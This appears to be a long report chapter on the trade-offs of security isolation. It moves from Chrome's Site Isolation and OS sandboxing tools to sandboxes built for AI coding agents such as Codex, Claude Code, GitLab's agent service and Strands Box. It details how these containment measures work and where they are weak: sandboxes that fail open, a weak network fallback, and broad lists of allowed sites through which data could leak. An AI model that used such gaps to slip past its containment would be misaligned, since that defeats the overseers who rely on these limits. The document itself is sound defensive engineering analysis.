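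The following month, Google's Project Zero security team disclosed the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. To save time, modern processors predict which instructions will come next and start on them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the work leaves traces. A program can detect these traces by timing later operations and use them to infer the contents of memory it should not be able to read. Code on a web page might therefore read anything in its own process, even if the browser had no bugs.

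Chrome 67 turned Site Isolation on by default on desktop about half a year later. Google's *Mitigating Spectre with Site Isolation in Chrome* (2018) reports that the feature was on for 99% of desktop users, with 1% held back for comparison, and that it increased memory use by 10–13%.

The project began years before Spectre, with the goal of containing hijacked renderers, but Spectre seems to have changed the order of the work. Google first released a version that was enough against Spectre-style attacks, which can read memory but cannot send false requests to the browser process. The checks needed to contain a fully hijacked renderer were unfinished at launch and arrived only with Chrome 77 in 2019.

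Reis and colleagues also write that the team was willing to accept 9–13% more memory use because Spectre attacks were severe and the other defences had drawbacks. One defence made the browser's clocks less precise, which was easy to get round and disabled a feature that some web applications needed. Another had the JavaScript compiler block risky speculative execution, which slowed some workloads by up to 15% and still missed some variants of the attack. With Site Isolation on, Chrome could drop both. After Spectre, going without isolation meant keeping defences with these drawbacks, whereas before it Chrome could have carried on as it was with no added overhead.

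Reis and colleagues mention no memory limit set in advance, so it is impossible to know how much the team would have accepted without Spectre. The company option came out before Spectre was publicly disclosed, but Google's own researchers had found flaws of this kind, so the Chrome team may have known something by then. Most likely, the project would have shipped in some form anyway, and Spectre brought the launch forward and settled the argument about memory.

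Chrome's years of earlier work mattered at least as much. Other browsers faced the same flaws in January 2018, but none of the major ones could put frames in separate processes. *Site Isolation (Fission) now appears to be active in Firefox on Android* (2026), a thread on the Privacy Guides forum, reports that Firefox turned on site isolation by default for Android phones in January 2026, eight years after Spectre. The desktop version already had it. An emergency can speed up the release of a protection that is nearly ready, but it can't replace work like Chrome's five years of engineering.

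### Less protection on phones

Spectre affected phones too, but Google did not accept the same overhead there. Phones have less memory, and Android closes background pages to save it, which leaves fewer processes to share. In 2019, Chrome 77 brought a narrower form of site isolation to Android phones with at least 2 GB of memory. It isolated only sites where people enter passwords, starting with a list of common login sites and adding others when the user typed a password on them. This kept the extra memory to 3–5%.

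Google later extended isolation to sites that people log into through another company's account and sites that request it through a security setting. Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation* lists where isolation is still missing: Android phones with less than 2 GB of memory (which tend to be the cheapest), the component that other Android apps use to show web pages, and Chrome on iPhones. The iPhone version runs on the WebKit engine, so it can isolate sites only if WebKit supports it.

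Google's *Advancing Protection in Chrome on Android* describes a setting for people at unusual risk, such as journalists and elected officials. The setting isolates every site on phones with at least 4 GB of memory. Google reasons that no single default can suit the billions of people who use Chrome and Android.

Developers of AI agents could likewise reserve an expensive reviewer for actions that touch credentials or private data. However, Chrome had an unusually good signal, because a password box reliably indicates that a site holds something worth stealing, while a harmful command from an agent can look quite ordinary.

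### Why one vendor could pay for everyone

Google did nearly all of the work for Site Isolation itself, whereas Tahoma relied on website owners and users to do part of it. Google wrote the browser, so it could change both sides of every boundary. It could also try each stage on a small percentage of users, watch for crashes and slow pages, and send the finished version to everyone in a routine update. Most website owners and users had nothing to install or configure.

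As with stack cookies, one maker, Google, did the work for everybody, so even five years of effort by hundreds of people came to very little per user. The makers of widely used harnesses are in a similar position, since a monitor or sandbox they build once can reach all their customers.

Google decided how much extra memory Chrome would use to isolate sites, without asking most users. That is reasonable for a defence against attacks that few users could assess, but it means that how much protection people get depends on how much overhead the vendor considers tolerable.

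### Keeping the walls up

Reis and colleagues write that in the six months after Site Isolation launched, Google received two reports of bugs that let one site read another's pages, compared with nine in the six months before, though these numbers are small. Site Isolation contained both of the later bugs. Reis's team also expected researchers to turn to the data Site Isolation left exposed, and had already seen 14 bugs that exposed images or media from other sites, which it does not protect.

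Google was still fixing bugs in Chrome's isolation code in 2026. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-15131* (2026) records a flaw in the code for moving between pages that let a crafted web page bypass site isolation. Google rated it medium severity and fixed it in July. A flaw in the successor to the cross-site filter had the same effect. Google rated it low severity and fixed it in Chrome 157 in the autumn.

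Bawa (2026) writes in *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* that Google's engineers have begun using Rust, a memory-safe language, to rewrite the code that decides which site's data a renderer may have. This small piece of code is an obvious place to start because every renderer's limits depend on it. The engineers have also removed almost all the cases in which a check failed because the browser process lacked the information it needed.

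The boundaries have also become finer. Chrome 92 separated extensions from each other, and since version 127 the desktop browser has given a separate process to frames that a website marks as untrusted, even when they come from the same site. Chrome has begun to retire an old feature that let pages on different subdomains access each other, which its engineers had to design around in 2018. The feature is now off unless a site asks to keep it.

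Meanwhile, the number of security fixes is growing. Bawa says more security bugs are turning up because AI models have become better at finding them, and that the team is looking for architectural changes that would make whole categories of bug rarer and less harmful. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) lists 230 security fixes across the whole browser in Chrome 153 alone.

Anyone who repackages the browser has to keep up with this pace. Debian, a version of Linux whose volunteers prepare their own Chromium packages, had 303 open security issues against the package in its "trixie" release in mid-November 2026. One was the filter flaw that Google had fixed in Chrome 157, a version Debian had not yet packaged.

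## Optional sandboxing tools in open-source software

Few open-source projects could put hundreds of engineers on a sandbox, as Google did for Chrome, but operating systems offer ready-made tools that developers can use to restrict a program from within its own code. Using these tools is optional, so their uptake shows what happens when each program's developers decide whether a protection is worth the work.

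### Five tools and a small example

A program opens files, sends data and starts other programs by making system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each of the five tools lets a program give up some of these abilities, usually after startup and before it handles outside data. The kernel enforces the limits, so an attacker who later takes over the program cannot simply switch them off.

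- Seccomp, on Linux, runs a filter before every system call. The filter can allow the call, refuse it or kill the program. It can check numbers passed with the call but not file names.
- Landlock, also on Linux, limits what a program can do with particular files and folders.
- Capsicum, on FreeBSD, confines a program to what it already has open, plus the contents of any folder it has open.
- Pledge, on OpenBSD, has the program declare which groups of operations it will still need. OpenBSD's *pledge(2)*, the manual page, lists about three dozen.
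- Unveil, also on OpenBSD, hides all files except those under the paths that the program names.

OpenBSD's version of `cat`, a command that prints the contents of files, shows how short a pledge can be. Polo (2021), in *Comparing sandboxing techniques*, gives its two permissions, which fit on one line:

```
pledge("stdio rpath", NULL);
```

The first word covers reading and writing files that are already open, along with routine chores such as managing memory. The second covers opening files to read them. If the program tries anything else, the kernel kills it. A seccomp filter for a similar program has to list the system calls themselves. In outline:

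```
unexpected type of processor: kill
allow read, write, openat, close
allow fstat, lseek
allow brk, mmap, munmap
... and every other call the program makes
anything else: kill
```

The filter has to check the processor because the same number can refer to different system calls on different processors. The list of system calls is hard to write because standard libraries make many of them, so those calls don't appear in the program's source code. In pledge, the single word "stdio" stands for about 70 system calls.

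That convenience makes pledge less precise. Anderson, who helped design Capsicum, objects in *A comparison of Unix sandboxing techniques* that pledge's groups do little to restrict a complex program, since a program that must write one private file gets permission to write every file its user could change. OpenBSD has since added unveil, which limits the files a program can access. Seccomp is more precise, but that doesn't guarantee a sensible policy. Anderson gives the example of a filter that blocks one call for opening files and allows another that can do the same thing.

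### How many packages use them

In *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems*, Alhindi and Hallett (2024) searched the packages of four operating systems: OpenBSD, FreeBSD, and two versions of Linux, Debian and Fedora. A package is a program, library or other component that users can install separately. They downloaded the source code in 2023, looked for commands that switch on a sandbox, discarded matches in comments and tests, and checked the remaining packages by hand. They also counted packages that depend on a sandboxed one, sometimes through a long chain of other packages, and checked which processes were sandboxed just after a fresh installation started up.

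| System | Packages | Use a tool directly | Depend on a package that does | Sandboxed processes after start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debian | 59,893 | 406 (0.68%) | 17% | 5 of 120 |
| Fedora | 63,706 | 396 (0.62%) | 37% | 16 of 137 |
| OpenBSD | 7,700 | 114 (1.48%) | 25% | 33 of 36 |
| FreeBSD | 30,763 | 43 (0.14%) | 45% | 3 of 47 |

Across all four systems, 0.6% of packages used a sandboxing tool directly, and only OpenBSD exceeded 1%. No package used Landlock except in tests and samples.

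These percentages are rough. Some packages contain only documentation and have nothing to sandbox, which makes direct use look rarer than it is. But Debian's 406 packages include 97 variants of the Firefox browser, which inflates the count.

The figures for indirect use are much weaker evidence of protection. Vagrant, a tool for managing virtual machines, counts as sandboxed because it depends on the OpenSSH client, but the client's sandbox restricts only the client, not the rest of Vagrant. Because of this weakness, which Alhindi and Hallett acknowledge, the 17–45% range is not an estimate of how much software runs under restrictions.

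They identify several obstacles. Developers must know which system calls and files their program needs, and this gets harder as the program grows. Some must first split the program into parts. When a rule is wrong, the program usually crashes, and on Linux the developer needs extra tools to find out why. The tools also differ between operating systems, so a program that runs on three of them may need three sandboxes.

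Polo sandboxed gmid, a small server that sends out files and can run scripts. The scripts needed more access than the network-facing part, so Polo split the server into two processes and wrote a sandbox for each operating system. By Alhindi and Hallett's count, Capsicum took 28 lines of code, pledge and unveil 96, and seccomp 549.

Slowdown ruled out many memory protections, but it is not among the obstacles here. Alhindi and Hallett cite an earlier review that found sandbox research concentrated on slowdown and neglected whether people could use the results. If that review is right, researchers spent much of their effort measuring a problem that was not holding developers back.

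### Why OpenBSD had less trouble

*A Measurement Study on the Adoption of Pledges and Unveils* (Ruohonen, Sierszecki and Tiwari, 2026) followed two OpenBSD sandboxing tools, pledge and unveil, through 19 releases and found that their use grew steadily and roughly linearly. Developers had adapted many programs before the tools officially came out. Larger programs did not consistently contain more pledge and unveil calls. The paper concludes that adoption is "not necessarily as troublesome" as the literature often suggests.

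The two studies are compatible because they mostly look at different software. Ruohonen and colleagues studied the operating system itself, including its standard commands and services. Alhindi and Hallett counted packages written by outsiders, which excludes the core software of OpenBSD and FreeBSD. Their start-up figures do include core software, and OpenBSD's share there is 92%, compared with 1.5% for packages. The tools and the operating system are the same in both figures. The biggest difference is who maintains the programs, although services that run from start-up are also more obvious candidates for a sandbox than the average package.

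OpenBSD's developers could treat the whole system as one project. The flak blog post *going full pledge*, by one of those developers, describes adding pledge even to programs that hardly needed it, partly to prove that the idea would work beyond the first five programs, after which people tend to lose interest. The work also turned up bugs. A project can change its sandboxing rules more easily when it can also correct the programs that relied on the old ones. OpenBSD has withdrawn a permission for temporary files, for example, and any program that still requests it gets an error.

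The other reason is ease of use. DevSecFlops' *source code sandboxing* (2025), a developer's survey of these tools, attributes pledge's success to its simplicity and to the OpenBSD developers who maintain the system's versions of outside programs. According to the survey, developers must read about seven times as much documentation for seccomp as for pledge, and OpenSSH's change history shows that seccomp also needs considerable upkeep.

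FreeBSD's developers also maintain their own core software, and Capsicum needed the fewest lines of code in gmid, yet only three of 47 start-up processes used it. One likely reason is that Capsicum suits fewer programs. A program has to open everything it will need in advance, and any program it starts inherits the restrictions. This makes Capsicum impractical for a command shell, whose main purpose is to start other programs. OpenBSD's shell can use pledge because the limits normally lapse when another program starts. Polo considers this pragmatism a main reason pledge spread so widely.

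It also helps if someone has already divided the program into processes. OpenBSD developers' slides from 2018 list a separate pledge of four to seven words for each of Chrome's five process types. Google had already done the hard part of deciding what each process does.

On the five-part scale, pledge scores low for code changed and for upkeep of rules, at least in simple programs. Seccomp scores medium for code changed and medium to high for upkeep. Both score medium for broken compatibility until testing has caught the mistakes, because a program can break if its developer forgets something. The hypothesis that integration takes moderate effort fits seccomp reasonably well. But adoption differs between OpenBSD's core and its packages even though the same tools are available to both, which suggests that the amount of effort predicts adoption poorly unless one also knows who has to do the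 work.

### The work of writing rules

In a later experiment, *Playing in the Sandbox*, Alhindi and Hallett (2025) paid seven developers with seccomp experience to sandbox a 115-line program that checked whether a remote server was answering and kept a log. The developers had an hour and could use any documentation.

All seven wanted to allow only what the program needed, but they differed on what it needed. Six produced a working sandbox, allowing between 9 and 27 system calls and adding between 19 and 298 lines of code. The seventh copied an existing filter and spent the rest of the hour trying to understand it.

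Two of the six recorded the calls the program made and allowed them all, without separating startup from normal work. They therefore allowed 15 calls that the program never needed once it was running, including one for starting other programs. One of the two had ChatGPT write the filter from the recording. That filter failed as soon as the program renamed its full log file, which it had not done during the recording. Recording what an AI agent does is also an obvious way to get a first set of rules for it, but those rules would likewise allow everything that happened during the recording and block actions too rare to have been recorded.

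Only one developer restricted the details of a call, such as which files the program could write to. Others knew how but expected the extra rules to break when the program changed. One of them pointed out that moving the server to a newer type of network address would require revising the filter. Nobody restructured the program to allow a tighter sandbox.

Seven people working on one small program cannot show how developers in general behave. Alhindi and Hallett's package study found that about four fifths of the Linux packages with seccomp do restrict such details. Both results could hold if the few projects that adopt seccomp are unusually determined. One of them is arping, which checks whether a machine on the local network responds. Its seccomp filter allows only nine system calls and restricts four of these further, which makes it much tighter than its pledge version.

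One response is to simplify the rules. *Threadbox* (2025), a proposed sandbox modelled on pledge, reduces the named permissions to seven, on the grounds that many developers do not know what system calls are.

Splitting a program into compartments takes more work than filtering it. The 2024 survey of software compartmentalization, which covers 211 research efforts and 61 mainstream systems, finds that the practice is still far from common, despite early successes such as OpenSSH. In the mainstream systems, developers mostly decide by hand where to divide the program and what each part may do. They rely on long-established mechanisms and on code written for that one program, and make little use of recent research. The survey calls for simpler ways to define these rules and for research that meets the needs of production software.

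Developers who adopt a new isolation mechanism still have to decide where to set the boundary, because the right boundary depends on what the program is for. Similarly, somebody has to choose which folders an AI agent may change, even if a better sandbox can enforce that choice.

### Protection that programs inherit

A count of packages gives a screensaver the same weight as a web browser. The few hundred Linux packages that use seccomp include OpenSSH, Chrome and Firefox, which handle much of the hostile data that reaches a computer. Many of the development packages among them are container tools and virtual machine software, which are used to confine other programs. One such package can use seccomp to restrict thousands of programs whose developers have never heard of it.

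Android takes this furthest. Lawrence (2017), an engineer on Android's security team, describes how Android O installed a single seccomp filter in the process from which all apps descend. Every app inherits the filter, so app developers don't have to write any rules. A count of apps that call seccomp themselves would miss this inherited filtering.

The drawback of a shared filter is that it has to allow every system call a legitimate app might need. Android's filter blocks system calls that apps do not use or that Android does not officially support, but it applies the same rules to a torch app and a messaging app. Arping's nine-call filter is possible only because its developers knew exactly what the program does.

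The hope that developers everywhere would sandbox their own programs has therefore failed, but low direct use does not show that the tools failed, since platforms have put them to good use. Yet plenty of software gets a sandbox from neither its developers nor a platform. Landlock's *Integrations*, a list of projects that have adopted the tool or might, has only an unmerged proposal for the archive program p7zip and a worked example for the image converter ImageMagick. Both programs open files from strangers, and a user who runs them directly from an ordinary Linux command line gets no platform sandbox.

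Landlock has also gained users since the 2023 count found no real use. The list now has about 55 entries, a few of them still proposals, and most major versions of Linux enable Landlock by default. Even so, Jarkko, a developer writing to the Linux security mailing list in June 2026, thought applications made little use of it. Eight of the entries are AI agents or sandboxes for them, including OpenAI's Codex, although *Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that Codex now keeps Landlock only as a fallback.

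A coding agent runs compilers, installers and test programs that other people wrote, and almost none of these will restrict themselves. The harness therefore has to set limits before it starts a command, and those limits must also apply to any program the command starts. Seccomp, Landlock and Capsicum pass limits on to new programs by default. Pledge does so only if the parent program sets limits for its successors in advance. This leniency made pledge easy to adopt in a shell, but in an agent's sandbox it would let programs run without limits.

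Android's single filter is only a partial model for harness makers, because Google also decides which system calls Android apps may rely on. A harness maker can't decide this for the programs in a user's project, so it has to find limits that work for tools it has never seen.

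## Codex on Windows: building a sandbox for a coding agent

The model behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs on OpenAI's servers, but the harness runs on the developer's computer with all the developer's permissions. OpenAI released the command-line version in April 2025, and that version included a sandbox for Mac users because Apple builds one into macOS. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, found that Codex used a little-known and barely documented part of macOS for this sandbox.

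Windows had nothing as convenient. Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that when he joined the Codex team in September 2025, Windows users had two options. They could approve nearly every command, even one that only read a file, which wasted much of the time an agent is supposed to save. Or they could turn on Full Access mode and let Codex run anything without oversight.

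### Three Windows tools that did not fit

Wiesen first looked at what Windows already offered. AppContainer, its native app sandbox, provides a strong boundary, but it suits apps whose developers know in advance exactly what the app needs. Codex runs command shells, Python, package managers, build tools and whatever else the agent chooses, so nobody can list everything it will need beforehand.

Windows Sandbox is a virtual machine, a simulated computer with a fresh desktop that is deleted when the session ends. It can run almost any software behind a stronger boundary, but Codex has to work on the developer's real files with the developer's own tools. A separate desktop would have needed its own setup and a bridge to the real one. Windows Home also does not include Windows Sandbox.

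Anthropic did choose a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work, including on Windows. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says this is because office workers cannot be expected to judge shell commands, so they need a boundary that never depends on their approval. But Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and ran only code inside. Companies also complained that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine, and Anthropic could offer them only logs to read afterwards. A virtual machine is easier to justify for Cowork, which mostly needs one folder of documents, than for an agent that depends on everything a developer has installed.

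The third candidate was Mandatory Integrity Control, which assigns each process and file a trust level and stops a low-level process from changing anything at a higher level. OpenAI could have run Codex at the low level and relabelled the project folder to match, without administrator rights. But the new label would have let every low-level process on the computer change the folder, including those unrelated to Codex.

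### A prototype without administrator rights

OpenAI then built its own sandbox. It wanted the first prototype to work without administrator rights, which many people do not have on a work computer. The prototype had to limit file writes and network use.

For files, it combined two Windows features, security identifiers (SIDs) and write-restricted tokens. Windows gives every user and group a SID, and every file and folder has a list of which SIDs may do what with it. Software can also create a SID that belongs to no real user. A write-restricted token makes Windows check each write twice. The user must have permission, and so must at least one SID on a short list attached to the process.

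The prototype used them like this:

1. Setup created a SID called `sandbox-write`.
2. Setup gave that SID permission to write in the current project folder and in any other folders the user had listed.
3. Setup denied it write access to three subfolders, which hold the project's version history and the agent's settings.
4. Codex started each command with a write-restricted token that listed the new SID.

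If a command then tried to change the user's holiday photos, Windows would block it because `sandbox-write` did not have permission to write there, even though the user did.

The network limit was much weaker. Setting up Windows Firewall generally takes administrator rights, so the prototype instead changed the settings that common tools read before they connect. Web traffic went to a dead address, and Git, the usual tool for tracking versions of code, failed as soon as it tried to reach a server. The user could then approve the connection. But programs didn't have to use those settings. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory" and points out that many harmless programs would have ignored it, not just hostile ones.

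The prototype had three lesser drawbacks. Setting permissions could take a long time in some project folders, the changes stayed on the developer's real files, and changing the policy later meant editing those permissions again. OpenAI accepted these drawbacks to get a custom sandbox flexible enough for an agent, but it did not accept the weak network limit.

### Separate accounts, a firewall and two more programs

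Windows Firewall rules could not match the SID that the prototype had invented. A rule for `codex.exe` would not have covered the Git and Python processes that Codex starts, a rule for `python.exe` would also have blocked the developer's other Python programs, and a rule for the user would have blocked the developer's own network access. The solution was to run the agent's commands as a different user that a rule could match. OpenSSH has similarly run its unprivileged child process under a separate user ID since 2002.

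Creating users takes administrator rights, so OpenAI gave up its original aim of avoiding them. The setup step now requests those rights and creates two local accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`. Firewall rules block all outgoing traffic from the first and do not restrict the second. Setup also encrypts the accounts' passwords and stores them where the accounts themselves cannot read them.

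Windows normally stops one user from reading another's personal folder, so under the new accounts, commands that had worked in the prototype would have failed as soon as they opened a file there. Setup therefore grants the accounts read access to the developer's folder and to the usual places for installed programs. This can be slow, so it happens in the background while the developer works.

The design needed two extra programs. One handles setup, which keeps administrator rights out of the main program and Windows-only code out of the versions for other systems. The other is a small "command runner". `codex.exe`, running as the developer, could not reliably start a restricted process as another user, so it now starts the runner under the sandbox account, and the runner creates the restricted token and launches the command.

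| | First prototype | Final design |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator rights | Not needed | Needed for setup |
| Commands run as | The developer | One of two special accounts |
| Writing outside permitted folders | Windows blocks it | Windows blocks it |
| Network | Altered settings discourage it | The firewall blocks it |
| Reading | Whatever the developer can read | The same aim, but setup has to grant access |
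| Programs besides `codex.exe` | None | Setup program and command runner |

OpenAI had a commercial reason to finish the sandbox, because more than 500,000 developers had joined the waiting list for the Windows app, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex app lands on Windows after topping a million Mac downloads*. The app came out in March 2026, a few weeks after the Mac version, with the separate accounts already in place. Wiesen had joined the team about six months earlier. Chrome's Site Isolation, by comparison, took five years. OpenAI published the sandbox's code, and InfoQ's *How OpenAI Built a Secure Windows Sandbox for Codex Agents* (2026) covered the design in June.

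The remaining trouble is mostly on company-managed computers. According to OpenAI's help page, *Windows*, setup fails if the user declines the administrator prompt or if company policy forbids new accounts, firewall changes or the kind of login the sandbox accounts need. Moving a project or changing a policy can also break a working sandbox. OpenSSH's special user account caused similar trouble in 2017.

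When the full setup fails, Codex switches to the original prototype, now its "unelevated" mode. This falls between failing open and failing closed, because the agent can keep working with real limits on writing files and weak limits on network access. OpenAI tells companies to treat this mode as a stopgap.

Individual users also have some setup to do. *Codex tip*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, explains how to avoid "Access denied" errors and unnecessary reviews by checking which copy of PowerShell they have, running the setup command as an administrator and editing a settings file.

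### How much macOS and Linux supply

On macOS, Codex writes a profile for Seatbelt, the built-in sandbox, and starts the command under it. The user installs nothing. OpenAI can change the limits by changing how Codex generates the profile, whereas on Windows it may have to alter permissions across the user's disk.

Linux is less uniform. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes a version that used Landlock to limit file access and seccomp to block the network. Codex has since moved to bubblewrap, a tool that gives a program its own restricted view of the system, alongside seccomp. OpenAI's user guide, *Sandbox*, says to install bubblewrap first and warns that some versions of Linux restrict a kernel feature it may need. The move also ended support for the first version of Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs on Windows. Even where the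 operating system supplied most of the mechanism, OpenAI rebuilt its sandbox within about a year.

Containers are another awkward case. Many developers already work in a container, an isolated environment that shares the host's kernel, and it may block the operations Codex needs to build its sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* advises letting the container provide the isolation and turning Codex's own sandbox off.

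### The default limits

The default limits are OpenAI's guess about what most developers' tools need. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* (November 2026) explains the guess for each kind of access.

Commands may write inside the workspace, the folder the developer is working in, so that Codex can edit code without asking about every change. The version history and Codex's settings in that folder remain read-only. If the folder has no version control, Codex recommends starting in read-only mode, presumably because a bad edit would be harder to undo.

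Commands that Codex runs in the sandbox can read almost anything the user can read. Compilers and build tools rely on libraries and configuration files scattered across the computer, so limiting them to the project's files would break many ordinary tasks. The drawback is that the commands may also be able to read files containing passwords or access keys.

Commands have no network access, so they can't upload what they have read. But a developer's tools often need to download libraries for a project, so the user has to approve those downloads or change the settings.

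The permissive rule for reading files is defensible only because the rule for the network is strict. Anthropic similarly considers its own sandbox effective only if it limits both files and the network. If a developer turns on the network to avoid a few prompts, every readable secret on the computer can leave it. Under the older settings, turning on the network allows connections to anywhere, and a separate feature, off by default, restricts them to chosen sites.

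The cloud version of Codex handles downloads more neatly by starting each task with a setup phase that has network access and any passwords it needs. Before the agent starts work, Codex removes the passwords and, unless the user has chosen otherwise, cuts off the network. This is the same order as with pledge, and it works best when the agent does not need another library partway through the task.

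Users with other needs can write a permission profile, a named set of rules for files and websites. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes three built-in profiles: read-only, workspace and full access. A custom profile can start from either of the first two. In outline, one for a small web project might be:

```
start from: workspace
files ending in .env: no access
network: on, through the filtering proxy
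    the package registry: allow
    everything else: block
```

When two file rules conflict, Codex applies the more specific one, or the "deny" rule if they are equally specific. A user can therefore allow access to a broad area and block parts of it, such as files ending in `.env`, which often hold passwords. When website rules conflict, Codex always applies the "deny" rule. If the sandbox cannot enforce a rule on a particular system, Codex fails closed by refusing to run the command.

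Profiles cover only the commands that Codex runs on the local computer. Browser tools, connections to outside apps and approved escalation requests have their own controls, so even a careful profile covers only part of what a company's agents can do.

### How OpenAI configures its own agents

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the rules for the company's own staff as of May. Administrators set requirements that users cannot override. Staff may use the read-only or workspace mode, but they cannot switch to full access to avoid the prompts. A second model handles some of the escalation requests.

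The network rules let Codex connect freely to expected sites, such as OpenAI's own and Microsoft's login page, and block it from listed sites, such as a popular one for sharing text. Connecting to any other site requires approval. Web searches return pages from OpenAI's stored copies instead of the live web, which gives outsiders fewer chances to plant instructions.

Some of the settings are looser than the public defaults. The sample configuration lets Codex write anywhere in the developer's main projects folder, not just in the current project. Certain harmless commands, such as viewing a proposed code change, run outside the sandbox without approval. Even the company that built the sandbox found that the standard limits got in the way of routine work.

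OpenAI also logs the user's requests, which actions were approved, what each tool returned and which connections the network rules blocked. An ordinary security log might record that a process changed a file, but not the request that led to the change. When security software raises an alarm, another AI agent reads the Codex logs and passes its analysis to the security team. Codex can also send its logs to a separate system to make it harder for an intruder to erase them, a risk that worried Saltzer and Schroeder.

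The same logs show how often the network rules interrupt people and where those rules need adjusting. OpenAI has staff who can adjust them continuously. A small company that copies the configuration will still have to maintain it, probably without a security team.

### Anthropic's sandbox as a ready-made part

In October 2025, Anthropic released the sandbox from Claude Code, its coding agent, as open-source software that other developers could build into their own products. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that this "sandbox runtime" uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. A command inside it can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes on traffic for approved sites and asks the user about new ones.

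In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%. The figure measures convenience, not security, but it helps explain why vendors built sandboxes. Stack cookies and Site Isolation gave users no visible benefit. An agent's sandbox spares users the fatigue of approving routine commands, which gives vendors a reason to build it even if customers never ask about security.

Anthropic also uses a proxy to protect credentials. In the web version of Claude Code, the agent's copy of Git holds a limited credential that works only with the proxy. The proxy checks that the agent is sending code to the right branch of the project, then attaches the real access token and forwards the request to GitHub. The agent can use the token for approved purposes but never holds it, just as OpenSSH's child process can get a signature without having access to the key. Cloudflare's *Agents have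 their own computers with Sandboxes GA* describes a similar feature in its hosted sandboxes. The method is easy to adopt in other systems because it requires nothing from the model and few changes to the tools.

### GitLab's reuse, and what happens when the sandbox cannot start

GitLab, whose platform hosts and tests code, built Anthropic's runtime into its agent service. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, the standard image, the package of software in which an agent's job runs, already includes the runtime. Customers who use that image get the sandbox without any setup, and those with their own image can install the runtime with a few lines.

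By default, however, this sandbox fails open. If the runtime is missing or lacks the system privileges it needs, the job prints a warning in its log and runs without any of the network rules. GitLab says it does this to keep jobs running. Few people are likely to read the log when a job succeeds, so a company could wrongly believe for months that the rules were in force.

GitLab has since added an option that makes jobs fail when the sandbox cannot start. An administrator can turn it on for a whole organisation, and individual projects cannot turn it off. The option checks only that the runtime's command is present and works, so GitLab cautions that the option cannot guarantee isolation for projects that supply their own image or setup script. OpenSSH's developers made the same change for everybody, whereas each GitLab customer has to know about the option and turn it on.

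Grida, a much smaller project that cites Anthropic's runtime as a reference, takes a stricter approach. According to its *Desktop agent authority*, the agent gets no command shell on Windows, where Grida's sandbox is not yet enabled, but can still use some built-in file functions. A small project can withhold a feature more easily than GitLab, which had paying customers whose jobs would have stopped.

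Reuse did not remove the upkeep either. GitLab's *2026-06-03* (2026) records an incident in which agent jobs in new or uncustomised projects could not start. A change to the default configuration had made them depend on WebSockets, long-lived connections that the sandbox's proxy did not support. The jobs failed only when the sandbox was on, and failures like this encourage people to turn it off.

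Other adjustments followed from how models behave. The original rules allowed writing only in the project folder and one special folder, but models kept trying to use `/tmp`, Linux's usual folder for temporary files. GitLab's *Allow /tmp writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* proposes opening `/tmp` and moving the platform's own files somewhere protected. Agents pick up such habits in training, so rule writers have to discover them by watching the agents work.

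Projects can also connect agents to outside tool servers, but these stopped working under the network limits. GitLab's *Duo Workflow Flows should gracefully skip repo-level MCP configuration in sandbox mode* proposes skipping those servers quietly, without loosening the isolation.

It is hard to choose a list of approved websites that works for everyone. Jobs can normally reach only GitLab and the local machine. Most projects need to download libraries, so GitLab offers a recommended list that customers can turn on. It has more than 150 entries, some covering whole families of addresses, and GitLab warns that agents could leak data through them. A shorter list would be safer but would suit fewer projects.

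Packaging has continued to get simpler. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes that run a coding agent's commands (Claude Code, Codex or Pi) inside a separate Linux sandbox. The simplest demonstration takes two commands to start. The user still has to decide which folders and sites the agent may use.

### Rules that depend on earlier actions

All the limits described so far are fixed while a command runs. Whether the command may use the network, for example, doesn't depend on what the agent did earlier. Amazon Web Services addressed this in Strands Box, an open-source sandbox it released as a preview in October 2026. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* describes a design that combines Seatbelt with a record of the agent's actions.

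In Strands Box, the agent's shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic each pass through a checkpoint. Each checkpoint applies the decisions of a policy engine and writes to a shared history. A rule can therefore block outgoing web requests once the agent has read a customer file, whichever tool read it. Other rules can let an agent publish code only after its tests have passed, or cap its payments at $100 a day. OpenSSH's monitor also changes what it allows as a login proceeds, but its stages are fixed in the program, whereas each Strands Box deployer can write new ones.

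This could ease the trade-off in Codex's defaults. An agent could download libraries freely until it opened something private, and only then lose network access. Most tasks might never trigger the restriction.

This design enlarges the trusted computing base. Seatbelt still confines the agent, but the policy now also depends on two interpreters, a tool broker and a network gateway all working correctly. Marc Brooker, who wrote AWS's account of the design, accepts that "more code means more opportunity for bugs", and that a bug here could let the agent bypass the policy. AWS wrote the code in Rust and tested it heavily, but the design still goes against Saltzer and Schroeder's preference for small mechanisms. Only experience will show whether the extra rules prevent more harm than the extra code causes.

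The rules are also harder to write, because they use Dogwood, a policy language that AWS introduced in August 2026. Brooker concedes that Dogwood policies can look difficult and suggests having coding agents write them. That would save a lot of work, but someone would still have to check that an untrusted model had written sensible limits for an agent, and an unfamiliar policy language is not much easier to read than to write. Files that the user grants directly bypass the policy engine and its history, so a deployer has to decide which files matter enough to route through the checkpoints. So far Strands Box runs only on recent Macs.

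### The five scores

The Codex sandbox can be scored separately on Windows and macOS, with GitLab's reuse of Anthropic's runtime as a third case.

| Part of the cost | Codex on Windows | Codex on macOS | GitLab's reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changed | Medium | Low to medium | Low |
| Running cost | Low | Low | Low |
| Broken compatibility | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Upkeep of rules | Medium | Medium | Medium |
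| Who pays | OpenAI, company IT departments, users | OpenAI, users | Anthropic, GitLab, its customers |

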